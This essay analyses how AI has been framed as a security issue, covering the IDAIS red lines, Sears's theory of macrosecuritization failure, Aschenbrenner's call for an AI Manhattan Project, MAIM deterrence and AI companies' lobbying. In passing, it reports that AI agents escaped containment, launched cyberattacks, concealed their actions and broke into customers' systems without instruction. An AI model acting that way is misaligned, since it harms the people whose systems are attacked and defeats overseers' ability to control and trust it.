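The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, went further. Its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in 2025.

The participants in Beijing agreed on prohibitions that they published as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarizes these as bans on building systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The scientists compared the task to the cooperation that helped to avert nuclear war, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. They then presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm",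 according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the scientists' side. Officials might respond this way out of politeness to visitors, so this is weak evidence of moral support and no evidence of formal support.

The Venice statement warns that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic "for all of humanity", as quoted by Futurism. It also demands that national AI safety authorities make emergency agreements with one another and commit to registering models, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Developers would have to show their own country's authority that a system would not cross the red lines. An international body would coordinate the authorities and might later set standards for checking compliance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*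 says countries could enforce these measures by making access to their markets depend on compliance.

This comes much closer to a complete securitizing move, although most of the measures resemble those used to regulate aircraft or medicines. Calls for enforcement have grown since then. In October 2026, about 400 researchers asked for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

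### Sears on why such appeals fail

Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar, had already offered an explanation of why states seldom act on warnings like these. He defended his dissertation on the subject in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023). He used the term "macrosecuritization failure" to describe states' repeated failure to take extraordinary action when humanity's survival is at stake.

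His starting point is that nobody has the authority to speak for humanity or the power to protect it. A national leader who declares an emergency has an army, a treasury and a police force, and the UN secretary-general has none of these. The great powers therefore decide together whether a warning about humanity leads to anything. They hear two competing accounts of the same technology. In what Sears called humanity securitization, the technology endangers everyone and states must restrain it together. In national securitization, the danger is that a rival will get it first. He named three conditions that influence which account wins:

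1. **The stability of the distribution of power.** When some great powers are rising and others are slipping, each has more reason to see a new technology as a way to gain or lose rank.
2. **The power and interests of domestic actors over state audiences.** Scientists, generals and companies compete to persuade the officials who decide, and some have much better access than others.
3. **Leaders' beliefs and perceptions about threats.** A president who thinks the shared danger is imaginary will not give anything up to avoid it.

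Warnings about a rival state have several advantages over warnings about human extinction. A rival has a name and a record of hostile acts, while human extinction has never happened. Governments employ many people to watch foreign armies and very few to study threats to humanity as a whole. Restraint is also risky for the government that stops first. Two governments may both sincerely want neither to build a dangerous system, but if they can't check what the other is doing, the one that stops alone may face the same danger and a stronger enemy, so both may keep building.

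The first of Sears's three cases was the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, from 1942 to 1946. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a line that *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis Jones, 2025) uses as an epigraph. It would be hard to make a stronger claim about survival. But the Americans wanted working controls before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs banned first. The plan failed, and both countries built arsenals.

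The second case, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, came closest of the three to success. Governments agreed to ban a whole class of weapons, but this was a partial success at best, because the treaty has no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly continued a large weapons programme. Agreement was also easier than it had been over nuclear weapons. The United States gave up little by signing, because it had already renounced its biological weapons and still had nuclear ones.

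The 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which is not among Sears's three cases, was a clearer success. One participant in the *Statement on AI Extinction* discussion said this was because few factories were involved and substitutes were available. In both agreements, the great powers could protect everyone without giving up anything they badly wanted, whereas AI developers and their governments would have to give up much more.

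Sears's third case was AI since 2014. He finished a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the years since are a fair test of his theory, and the events of 2026 mostly fit it. But the theory fits rather easily, because "leaders' beliefs" can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Three cases are also too few to show which of the conditions matters most. Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer a different explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue from the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992 that policy makers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats. If so, governments might put off action even without a dangerous rival.

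Sears's theory has since entered the argument about American AI policy, where Futerman used it against Leopold Aschenbrenner's call for a national AI project.

### When national measures help everyone

National measures help everyone when the danger would cross borders and the protection does not harm a rival. One example is the Venice scientists' proposal that each country require its own developers to demonstrate safety. A system that escaped control in California could do damage in Shanghai, so Chinese citizens would benefit from an American rule against releasing it, and Americans would benefit from a similar Chinese rule. Either government could start without first having to trust the other.

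Security measures set states against each other when they are meant to leave a rival worse off. The American chip controls of 2022 were meant to hold China back. They may have slowed some dangerous work, but they also gave Beijing a reason to build its own chip supply and to suspect that any American proposal for joint limits is also meant to hold China back.

### The lesson of the bomb

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears's work, uses the history of the atomic bomb to argue that if governments wait to cooperate until the danger is obvious, it may be too late.

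When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's existence. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, or even a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies, alliances and careers depended on the weapons, which made them difficult to remove. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. Here the dilemma becomes an argument for restraining AI quickly, although Schmidt and Work used Kissinger's very similar dilemma to argue for building it quickly.

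The second half of the argument is about incentives. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make a war far worse if deterrence failed. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes on most of the risk, so the gamble can look sensible to each leader and still end badly. If, for illustration, the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, a leader who served for four years would face a risk of about 4%, but the risk over a century would be about 63%.

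Voters don't correct for this. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that a nuclear war could well kill them, but few have called it one of their country's biggest problems. In 1986 the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues suggested that this was because people thought of nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and felt they could do nothing about it.

The argument may apply to AI, though less neatly. Many researchers treat advanced AI as a one-time danger that will mostly pass once developers learn to make such systems reliably safe. The article questions this, because making AI safe may be a long and messy process, more like curing all disease than curing polio, and a solution might not last. In that case the risk would recur every year, as it does with nuclear weapons. Governments keep those weapons mainly to prevent wars, whereas companies build AI because people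 will pay for it, and commercial interests could entrench AI faster than deterrence entrenched nuclear weapons. In September 2026, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, Anthropic repeated its warning about a risk to humanity in the prospectus for a share sale, while seeking a valuation of $2 trillion.

Rabitz, who studies the regulation of new technologies, is slightly more hopeful about timing. He argues that uncertainty makes cooperation hardest when a technology is new and that this problem eases later, though lock-in has the opposite effect. There might then be a period when governments know enough to act and are not yet too locked in to do so.

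### Who speaks for humanity

Sears wanted humanity-wide securitization to succeed. In a 2020 article he proposed "existential security", a policy framework with humankind as its referent object. Hobson and Corry credit him as the first scholar of existential risk to think seriously about what security means, but they worry about what would happen if governments adopted the idea.

They start with the word "humanity". In the past, people who claimed to speak for humanity or civilization excluded those they regarded as savages, and often treated them with great violence. Even an inclusive definition can hide that some people create most of the danger and others are more exposed to it. Whoever defines humanity and decides how to protect it gains a great deal of power.

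Hobson and Corry's second concern is that risks get treated as threats. An emergency can end when a specific threat does, but a government that claimed emergency powers against every condition that might lead to extinction would always have a reason to use them. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to global surveillance and policing people before they act.

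They also doubt that the language of security can be applied to the whole planet without carrying over national habits. It developed around sovereign states, enemies and exceptional powers, and applying it to humanity may imply a world state that nobody has chosen. They fear that existential security would become "the practices of a global security elite", with the strongest countries presenting their own interests as everyone's.

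Events so far have been closer to the failure that Sears described. No international body can stop an AI developer from doing anything, so there is little global power to abuse. But the objection applies to some of the proposals. If access to markets depended on meeting safety standards, the countries with the largest markets would have most of the influence over those standards, and a poor country with no AI industry could lose access to useful systems without having had a vote. The criticism would hold for an emergency authority working in secret, but a licensing body that published its reasons, heard appeals and gave such countries a share in decisions would answer much of it.

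### The appeals of late 2026

The warnings reached the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, at a meeting that France convened. Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke. The council can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto any binding measure.

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* has an urgency that the 2023 statement lacks. Bengio told the members that AI agents had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to hide what they had done, and he called this a threat that none of them "can contain alone". According to KSL, OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves reported that their agents had broken into customers' systems without instructions to do so, so the danger was no longer hypothetical for his audience. Yet he asked for ordinary measures: licences, liability insurance,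 incident reports, and proof of safety that independent experts could examine.

The response split largely as Sears would have expected. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company leaders that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", and the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted AI regulated as nuclear technology had been. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build a new global governance structure. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports all three remarks.

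China's position was more mixed. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for shared global governance, and Chinese party publications have printed their own warnings of existential risk. But ABC News also quoted Fu accusing unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and forcing other countries to take sides. His criticism is close to Hobson and Corry's objection, though it also suits a government that wants to spread its own country's models. A week before the meeting, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) summed up the difficulty as each country seeing the other as the problem.

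President Trump compared fears about AI to a series of supposed hoaxes and rejected cooperation with China. After a summit with Xi Jinping, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). The NSCAI had also argued for competition, but on the grounds that America might lose its lead. If both reasons are accepted, Washington would not want to cooperate under any balance of power. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's stance contrasted even with Xi's.

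Many Americans disagreed with him. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month and reported by KSL, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow development. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, but that Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as exaggerated or self-serving. A bipartisan effort to regulate AI had stalled in the Senate. The warnings therefore had wide moral support, but the people who could have given them formal support withheld it.

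In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) noted that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

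On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it while leading the G20 in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach the audience the Paris Call missed, but as of early December it was only a proposal.

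The campaign to securitize AI on humanity's behalf is at the second step of the four-step scale, partial acceptance. The Paris signatures are formal support, but what they support is voluntary promises by governments and companies that mostly agreed already.

Washington and Beijing have agreed on one small measure. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that, before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. They then agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to KSL, though Trump said days later that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. Either government could use such a channel without believing that AI could cause human extinction and without slowing down its own developers.

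## Situational Awareness and the call for an AI Manhattan Project

In June 2024, a year after the extinction statement, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He shared the signers' fear that very capable AI could get out of control, but he thought the United States had to build it first, in a government-directed crash programme like the Manhattan Project that produced the atomic bomb. That November, a congressional commission's first recommendation was a similar programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at every kind of mental work.

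### From a military lead to a government project

Aschenbrenner expected companies to reach AGI by about 2027. They would then run millions of copies of it to do AI research, making a decade of progress in a year. He expected this to produce superintelligence, AI far smarter than any person, by 2030.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would decide wars. He drew a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had far better sensors, stealth aircraft and guided weapons. The coalition won the ground war in a hundred hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner estimated its technological lead at twenty or thirty years. He argued that if superintelligent systems could do a century of military research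 in under ten years, a lead of one to three years would give the same advantage. He thought such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles on the ground.

Aschenbrenner argued that China could still compete in the AI race despite export controls. Chinese factories could already make chips good enough for training large models, if less efficiently than the best, and in ten years China had added electricity capacity roughly equal to the United States' total. China was behind on algorithms, but he believed its spies could easily steal them, or a finished model, from American companies. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlighted his prediction that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within twelve to twenty-four months.

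Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" because a government that took the danger seriously would also see how much it could gain by racing, so each side would expect the other to break the agreement. He therefore argued that safety depended on the democracies having a lead. A two-year lead would let them stop for six months if their tests gave worrying results, but a two-month lead would not.

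In the next chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argued that a government would have to be in charge. He believed that no company could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should command what Aschenbrenner considered the most powerful weapon ever built. He wrote that regulation might suit a slower technology, but that managing AI would be more like fighting a war in a year when the situation changed every week.

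Aschenbrenner thought events would persuade officials. In early 2020 he had watched American leaders dismiss covid and then, within weeks, shut down the country and spend trillions of dollars. With AI, the shock might be a model that helped a novice make a bioweapon, or the discovery of Chinese spies in an American laboratory. He expected the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027. The leading companies would then "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site under constant monitoring. He did not insist on nationalization and thought the companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. He also suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, since Congress and even the vice president had known nothing of the original Manhattan Project.

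Aschenbrenner's call for an AI Manhattan Project is close to a textbook securitizing move. It has a referent object in the free world, whose "very survival" is at stake, as well as an enemy, a deadline and an extraordinary measure. Unusually, Aschenbrenner presented it as a forecast. He wrote that his main claim was "descriptive", yet he also called the project the only sane option and argued that if it was coming anyway, it had better come early. Calling something inevitable makes it harder to oppose, and doing so spared him from having to show that the alternatives would fail. In *Parting Thoughts*, he dismissed calls for an indefinite pause in a single sentence as "clearly not the way".

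Early critics such as Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind AGI by 2027, but these doubts now look less convincing. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, by May 2026, most of the technical and infrastructure predictions he examined had come true, gained support or stayed on course.

### The commission's first recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000, during the debate over China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to monitor both China and the executive branch. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, gives this history in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. A Republican and a Democrat co-chair each hearing. Like the NSCAI, the commission can only advise.

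USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, begins its list of 32 recommendations by calling on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would fund them. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority under the rules for government defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so a chip company might have to keep its private customers waiting.

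The multiyear contracts would be ordinary procurement on a very large scale. The DX rating is also an existing power, but applying it to a whole commercial industry in peacetime would come close to an extraordinary measure.

The recommendation specifies no budget, deadline or agency to run the programme. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch". The commissioners also attached no safety conditions, although Aschenbrenner had wanted an American lead largely to allow time for safety work. It is unclear whether they got the idea from him, since the recommendation does not credit him and the comparison with the bomb is obvious. But people in Washington soon discussed the two texts together, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites both. It also warns that much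 of the equipment in American data centres depends on Chinese suppliers, so a project built with today's parts might include some that China had already sabotaged, and moving the supply chains home would take years.

The public part of USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) does not include the AGI programme. The programme may still be in the eighth recommendation, on advanced technology competition with China, which the commissioners put in a classified annex. Their public recommendations on AI mostly concerned chips. They wanted tracking technology in advanced chips and a rule that would let Chinese customers rent access to the most powerful ones through the cloud but not buy them.

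The commissioners later made the same argument for a race in quantum computing. They asked for a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, because "first-mover advantage could yield irreversible strategic consequences", and wrote in similar terms about robots and other autonomous systems. Wæver's strict standard would require AGI, quantum computing and robots each to take priority over every other issue, which is impossible. Congress could reasonably treat such warnings as a list of things to spend more on.

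The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights, and another on its use of data. That August, Kuiken, by then the vice chair, had told Reuters that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). He still argued in terms of competition with China, saying that American companies had nearly used up the open internet as training data, while China was collecting data from factories and businesses that no web crawler can reach.

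### Whether the warning starts the race

Futerman, a critic who writes for the AI safety community, read *Situational Awareness* through Sears's theory that warnings on humanity's behalf fail when great powers see the same technology as a matter of competition between nations. He counted "national security" 31 times in the text and "humanity" 6 times. Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly meant a danger to the human species, and three described a race with China. Aschenbrenner wrote that the scenario that most kept him awake was China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just before progress exploded. Futerman concluded that the essay presents China as the threat, whereas the extinction statement had presented AI as the threat.

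The counts show Aschenbrenner's emphasis, though he also writes at length about losing control of AI and about weapons that could kill whole populations. Futerman accepts that Aschenbrenner is not a simple nationalist and that he believes American leadership would be good for the world. But Futerman thinks this makes little difference in practice, since both sides in the Cold War claimed to be acting for everyone and still behaved as rivals.

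Futerman's larger claim is that *Situational Awareness* helps bring about the race it describes. Once officials believe that their country's survival depends on being first, they will hurry even when nobody is close behind. The Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb effort had failed, and American officials later armed against a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. A government in that frame of mind might never use its lead to work on safety, which was the reason for having one. Futerman also uses Aschenbrenner's military argument against him. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished, and a trillion-dollar building programme would be hard to hide.

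The events of the following two years support only part of this. Talk of a race is older than the essay, since the NSCAI made the same case to Congress in 2021. Futerman also suggested that AGI might be much further off unless governments paid for it. Companies have instead paid for enormous data centres themselves, because they expect to sell the results, and the race has continued without a government project. Washington also relaxed its export controls, according to Dubach. A government that thought its survival depended on staying ahead would be unlikely to do that.

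The framing has probably done more to discourage cooperation. At a hearing in June 2026, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Three months later, President Trump gave that lead as his reason for not working with China. The commission also met with some of the resulting distrust. When Kuiken led a delegation to China in July 2026, its first visit in seven years, many of the meetings it requested did not take place. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, told Reuters that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral investigator, and thinks it risky to let technology executives speak frankly to it. If so, years of hawkish recommendations have made it harder for the commissioners to find out what China is doing, and people who know less about a rival tend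 to assume the worst.

Futerman had written that national securitization is dangerous "definitionally", because it leads to what Sears called macrosecuritization failure. But Sears's definition of failure already includes states not doing enough to reduce the danger, and a reader objected that a definition can't prove a fact about the world. Futerman agreed that he had put it badly and called the definition slippery, since he could imagine states acting effectively even though an appeal on behalf of humanity had failed. That leaves the historical claim that national framings have usually crowded out restraint, which depends on Sears's case studies.

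The same reader defended Aschenbrenner on political grounds, arguing that opposition to any sensible AI policy was so strong that security officials might be the only people with enough influence over Republicans to get something done. Futerman answered that Republicans also care about things other than security, and that security establishments have a poor record. Events in 2026 lend the defence some support, because appeals on behalf of humanity have so far won almost nothing from the White House. But the reader was recommending conversations with security officials, which do not require a Manhattan Project, though the reader admitted expecting them to lead to one.

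### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different national security plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks had organized the extinction statement, Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and Wang ran Scale AI, which had just won a large defence contract. The paper describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt by hacking the project or, at the extreme, bombing its data centres. The three argued that because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, each power has reason not to make such a bid. They thought the great powers were already in this position.

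Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a Manhattan Project for AGI would probably provoke attacks on the data centres of the country pursuing it. They therefore disagree with Aschenbrenner about what a government should do, but like him they expect governments to treat superintelligence as a question of survival. Zvi Mowshowitz gives a reason to expect this in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. He writes that even someone who sees no danger of extinction should recognize that superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who is not developing it.

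*Superintelligence Strategy* is also a securitizing move, although a calmer one than *Situational Awareness*. It comes from outside government, addresses the officials who would have to watch foreign projects and threaten them, and normalizes attacks on another country's civilian infrastructure. Its proposal would also fail if those officials did not believe in it, because a threat of sabotage deters nobody unless security agencies on both sides are following AI closely and are willing to act.

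### Leicht's reply

A week after the paper appeared, Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* questioned the assumption the paper shared with Aschenbrenner. Leicht used "securitisation" for any shift of AI, or of decisions about its development and use, from civilian and commercial circles to the national security establishment. Many people in AI policy had stopped asking whether this should happen and were discussing how to do it well. Leicht saw little sign that it was happening. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked about its civilian benefits and passed up an easy chance to call it a military victory.

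Leicht thought the Manhattan Project was a poor model for AI, partly for commercial reasons. Companies could sell products on the way to more capable AI, so investors were already financing its development, and competition among American companies kept it moving. The government had to organize the atomic bomb because nobody else would have built it. A government takeover of AI might drive away investors and end the competition. He also thought that progress in general-purpose models was worth much less to armed forces than to the economy, because an army needs more reliability than an office does.

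The political barriers to a government takeover were cost and ideology. It would be expensive and heavy-handed, and the technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted the government to spend less and leave their industry alone. Even a committed China hawk could see AI as one of the few races that America was winning. The internet and the personal computer had transformed the economy and had great strategic value without the government taking them over.

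Why, then, did so many people predict the opposite? Leicht listed those who stood to gain:

- Leading AI developers, because a company with secure facilities and close ties to the government is hard for a start-up to displace.
- Companies that sell AI to the military, whose investors like to hear that demand is about to grow.
- Safety advocates, who had little hope of persuading Republicans to regulate a consumer product but might persuade them to make a strategic asset reliable.
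- People who wanted to convey how capable AI would become, and used government intervention as shorthand for "a really big deal".

Think tanks and researchers then adjusted to the prediction by rewriting their proposals in the language of security so as not to be left out, and money and attention followed. Leicht feared that a policy could be adopted this way without anyone having argued for it. The account does not show that the predictions were insincere, and Leicht allowed that he might be wrong about how much AI mattered to security. He also wrote that an external shock could remove the barriers.

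Leicht has been right so far about Aschenbrenner's project. Dubach found that by late May 2026 the AI companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, the law behind DX ratings, for such a project. Frontier AI is still privately funded. Aschenbrenner's timeline runs to 2028, so he could still be proved right.

Leicht's broader prediction that the industry would stay "commercial-first" and under civilian policy has been less accurate. In 2026 the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply chain risk, and an order in June took two AI models offline. These measures restrict private companies without replacing them. The commercial barriers Leicht describes explain why a government would not want to fund or run AI development, but they are a weaker obstacle to government bans. His low estimate of the security value of general-purpose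 models also looks dated now that AI agents have broken into companies' systems without being told to.

Leicht had also suggested that the contest with China might resemble Huawei against Apple more than one arms maker against another. In November 2026 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also invoked Huawei, but as a security warning. Its foreword compares cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to Huawei and ZTE equipment. American telephone carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable and worked, and removing it cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The committees were treating commercial competition as a security threat, so a market-led race offered less protection from securitization than Leicht had hoped.

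### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to an official AI Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. In the order, he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission is run by the Department of Energy, which, like its national laboratories, grew out of the wartime programme. The order also provides for security vetting and partnerships with private companies, both of which were part of the Manhattan Project.

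Trump's order directs officials to connect the government's supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models on them, and use the models to speed up research in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology, new materials and semiconductors. It does not make AGI the goal. Nor does it merge the AI companies, move their researchers to a secret site or take control of their models. Trump announced the effort publicly, whereas the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves kept whole towns secret. He could not create a large new budget by order, so the work depends on what Congress appropriates.

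The mission therefore belongs on the third step of the four-step scale, which covers measures within ordinary rules. The demand for a crash programme to build AGI has reached only the second step. Twelve commissioners endorsed it, and many members of Congress share the wish to stay ahead of China, but Congress has not voted for the programme or funded it. Officials have used the Manhattan Project more as a comparison than as a plan.

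### The case for ordinary institutions

Several critics reject the claim that there is an emergency. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares predictions about AGI to religious prophecies of the end of the world, and calls visions of states competing for AGI "hardly more reassuring than dystopic visions of robot apocalypse". The comparison may explain some of the tone of *Situational Awareness*, but it does not show that the predictions are wrong.

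Leicht's objections are more practical. When a technology becomes secret, the government can dismiss outside experts who disagree as uninformed, and legislators and voters can no longer see how officials weigh benefits against risks. The change is hard to undo because companies and agencies come to depend on the contracts. A military race may also give developers more reason to cut corners on safety. Leicht noted that Schmidt himself had warned, in a book with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie, that treating AI as a strategic weapon could destabilize relations between states.

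Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change, which is much slower, and they see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want to reform existing institutions, and they consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

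Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about how quickly AI capability becomes power. If an army needs years to test new weapons, train people to use them and rewrite its plans, a few months' lead in AI research gives it little advantage, and legislatures and regulators have time to act. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligent systems would do much of that work themselves. Cyberattacks are the hardest case for Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument, because an attacker can use a new model on the day it becomes available, while a hospital may take months to repair its software. Even then, a government can pay for repairs and backup systems through an ordinary budget without first winning a race to AGI.

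## AI companies as sources of security claims

Technology executives sat on the NSCAI and signed the extinction statement, but AI companies also make security claims in their own names, both when they lobby governments and when they release products. Sometimes they use a rivalry argument, saying that China will win the AI race unless Washington frees American developers from certain rules and helps them with electricity, data and contracts. Sometimes a company uses a danger argument, saying that its own model is too dangerous to release to everyone. A company making the danger argument asks less of the state. It decides who gets the model, and it wants officials to monitor the technology, test it and share intelligence about attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic have used both arguments.

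### What the companies wanted in 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on an AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. This stated goal gave companies good reason to describe whatever they wanted as a way of reaching it.

OpenAI (2025) wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. As evidence it cited R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released for free, though OpenAI rated R1 as at best equal to several American models. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI counted state laws among China's advantages, arguing that they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would tell the government about their models' capabilities and risks.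 In return, they would get classified threat intelligence, an easier path to government contracts, and relief from state rules on the security of frontier models.

OpenAI also called the freedom to train on copyrighted work "a matter of national security". It argued that Chinese developers would use the same material whatever the law said, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". It suggested a national security waiver from environmental review for new AI infrastructure. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, which authorizes the DX ratings, to get turbines and transformers to data centres sooner.

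Anthropic (2025) also wrote about staying ahead of China, but wanted a more active government. It expected AI to match the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and asked officials to treat the technology as "a critical national asset". It wanted them to keep the American AI Safety Institute and build up their own staff and classified computers for testing models. It said developers like itself should be required to test for critical risks if the evidence showed them. It also wanted tighter chip controls, including on the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Buyers in most countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic asked for a lower limit. Its other requests included 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and AI tools throughout the federal government.

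Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Like OpenAI, Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. But it thought existing export rules already overburdened American cloud providers, including itself. It also made two less obvious requests on security grounds. It asked the patent office to review more granted patents, because foreign owners of wrongly granted ones might block American AI, and it asked the government to rely less on older software suppliers, because it considered many of their products a security risk.

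Meta's main concern was its freedom to publish model weights. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta wrote that open models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and that export controls on them would let DeepSeek set the world's standard. Axios (2025) reported that IBM, which also publishes models, wanted export controls to focus on hardware and exclude weights. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, recommended export restrictions on some weights.

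All these companies named the same rival but disagreed about what would stop it, and each gave an answer that suited its business. Platformer, whose author disclosed having a partner at Anthropic, observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became known. OpenAI had also changed its position on regulation. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, recalled that the company had been loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two earlier.

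### Questions of survival

The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri objects that security language turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival". OpenAI's passage on copyright is an example. Courts and legislatures usually settle copyright questions by weighing the interests of writers against those of readers and inventors, but presenting the alternative as losing to China leaves no room for that weighing.

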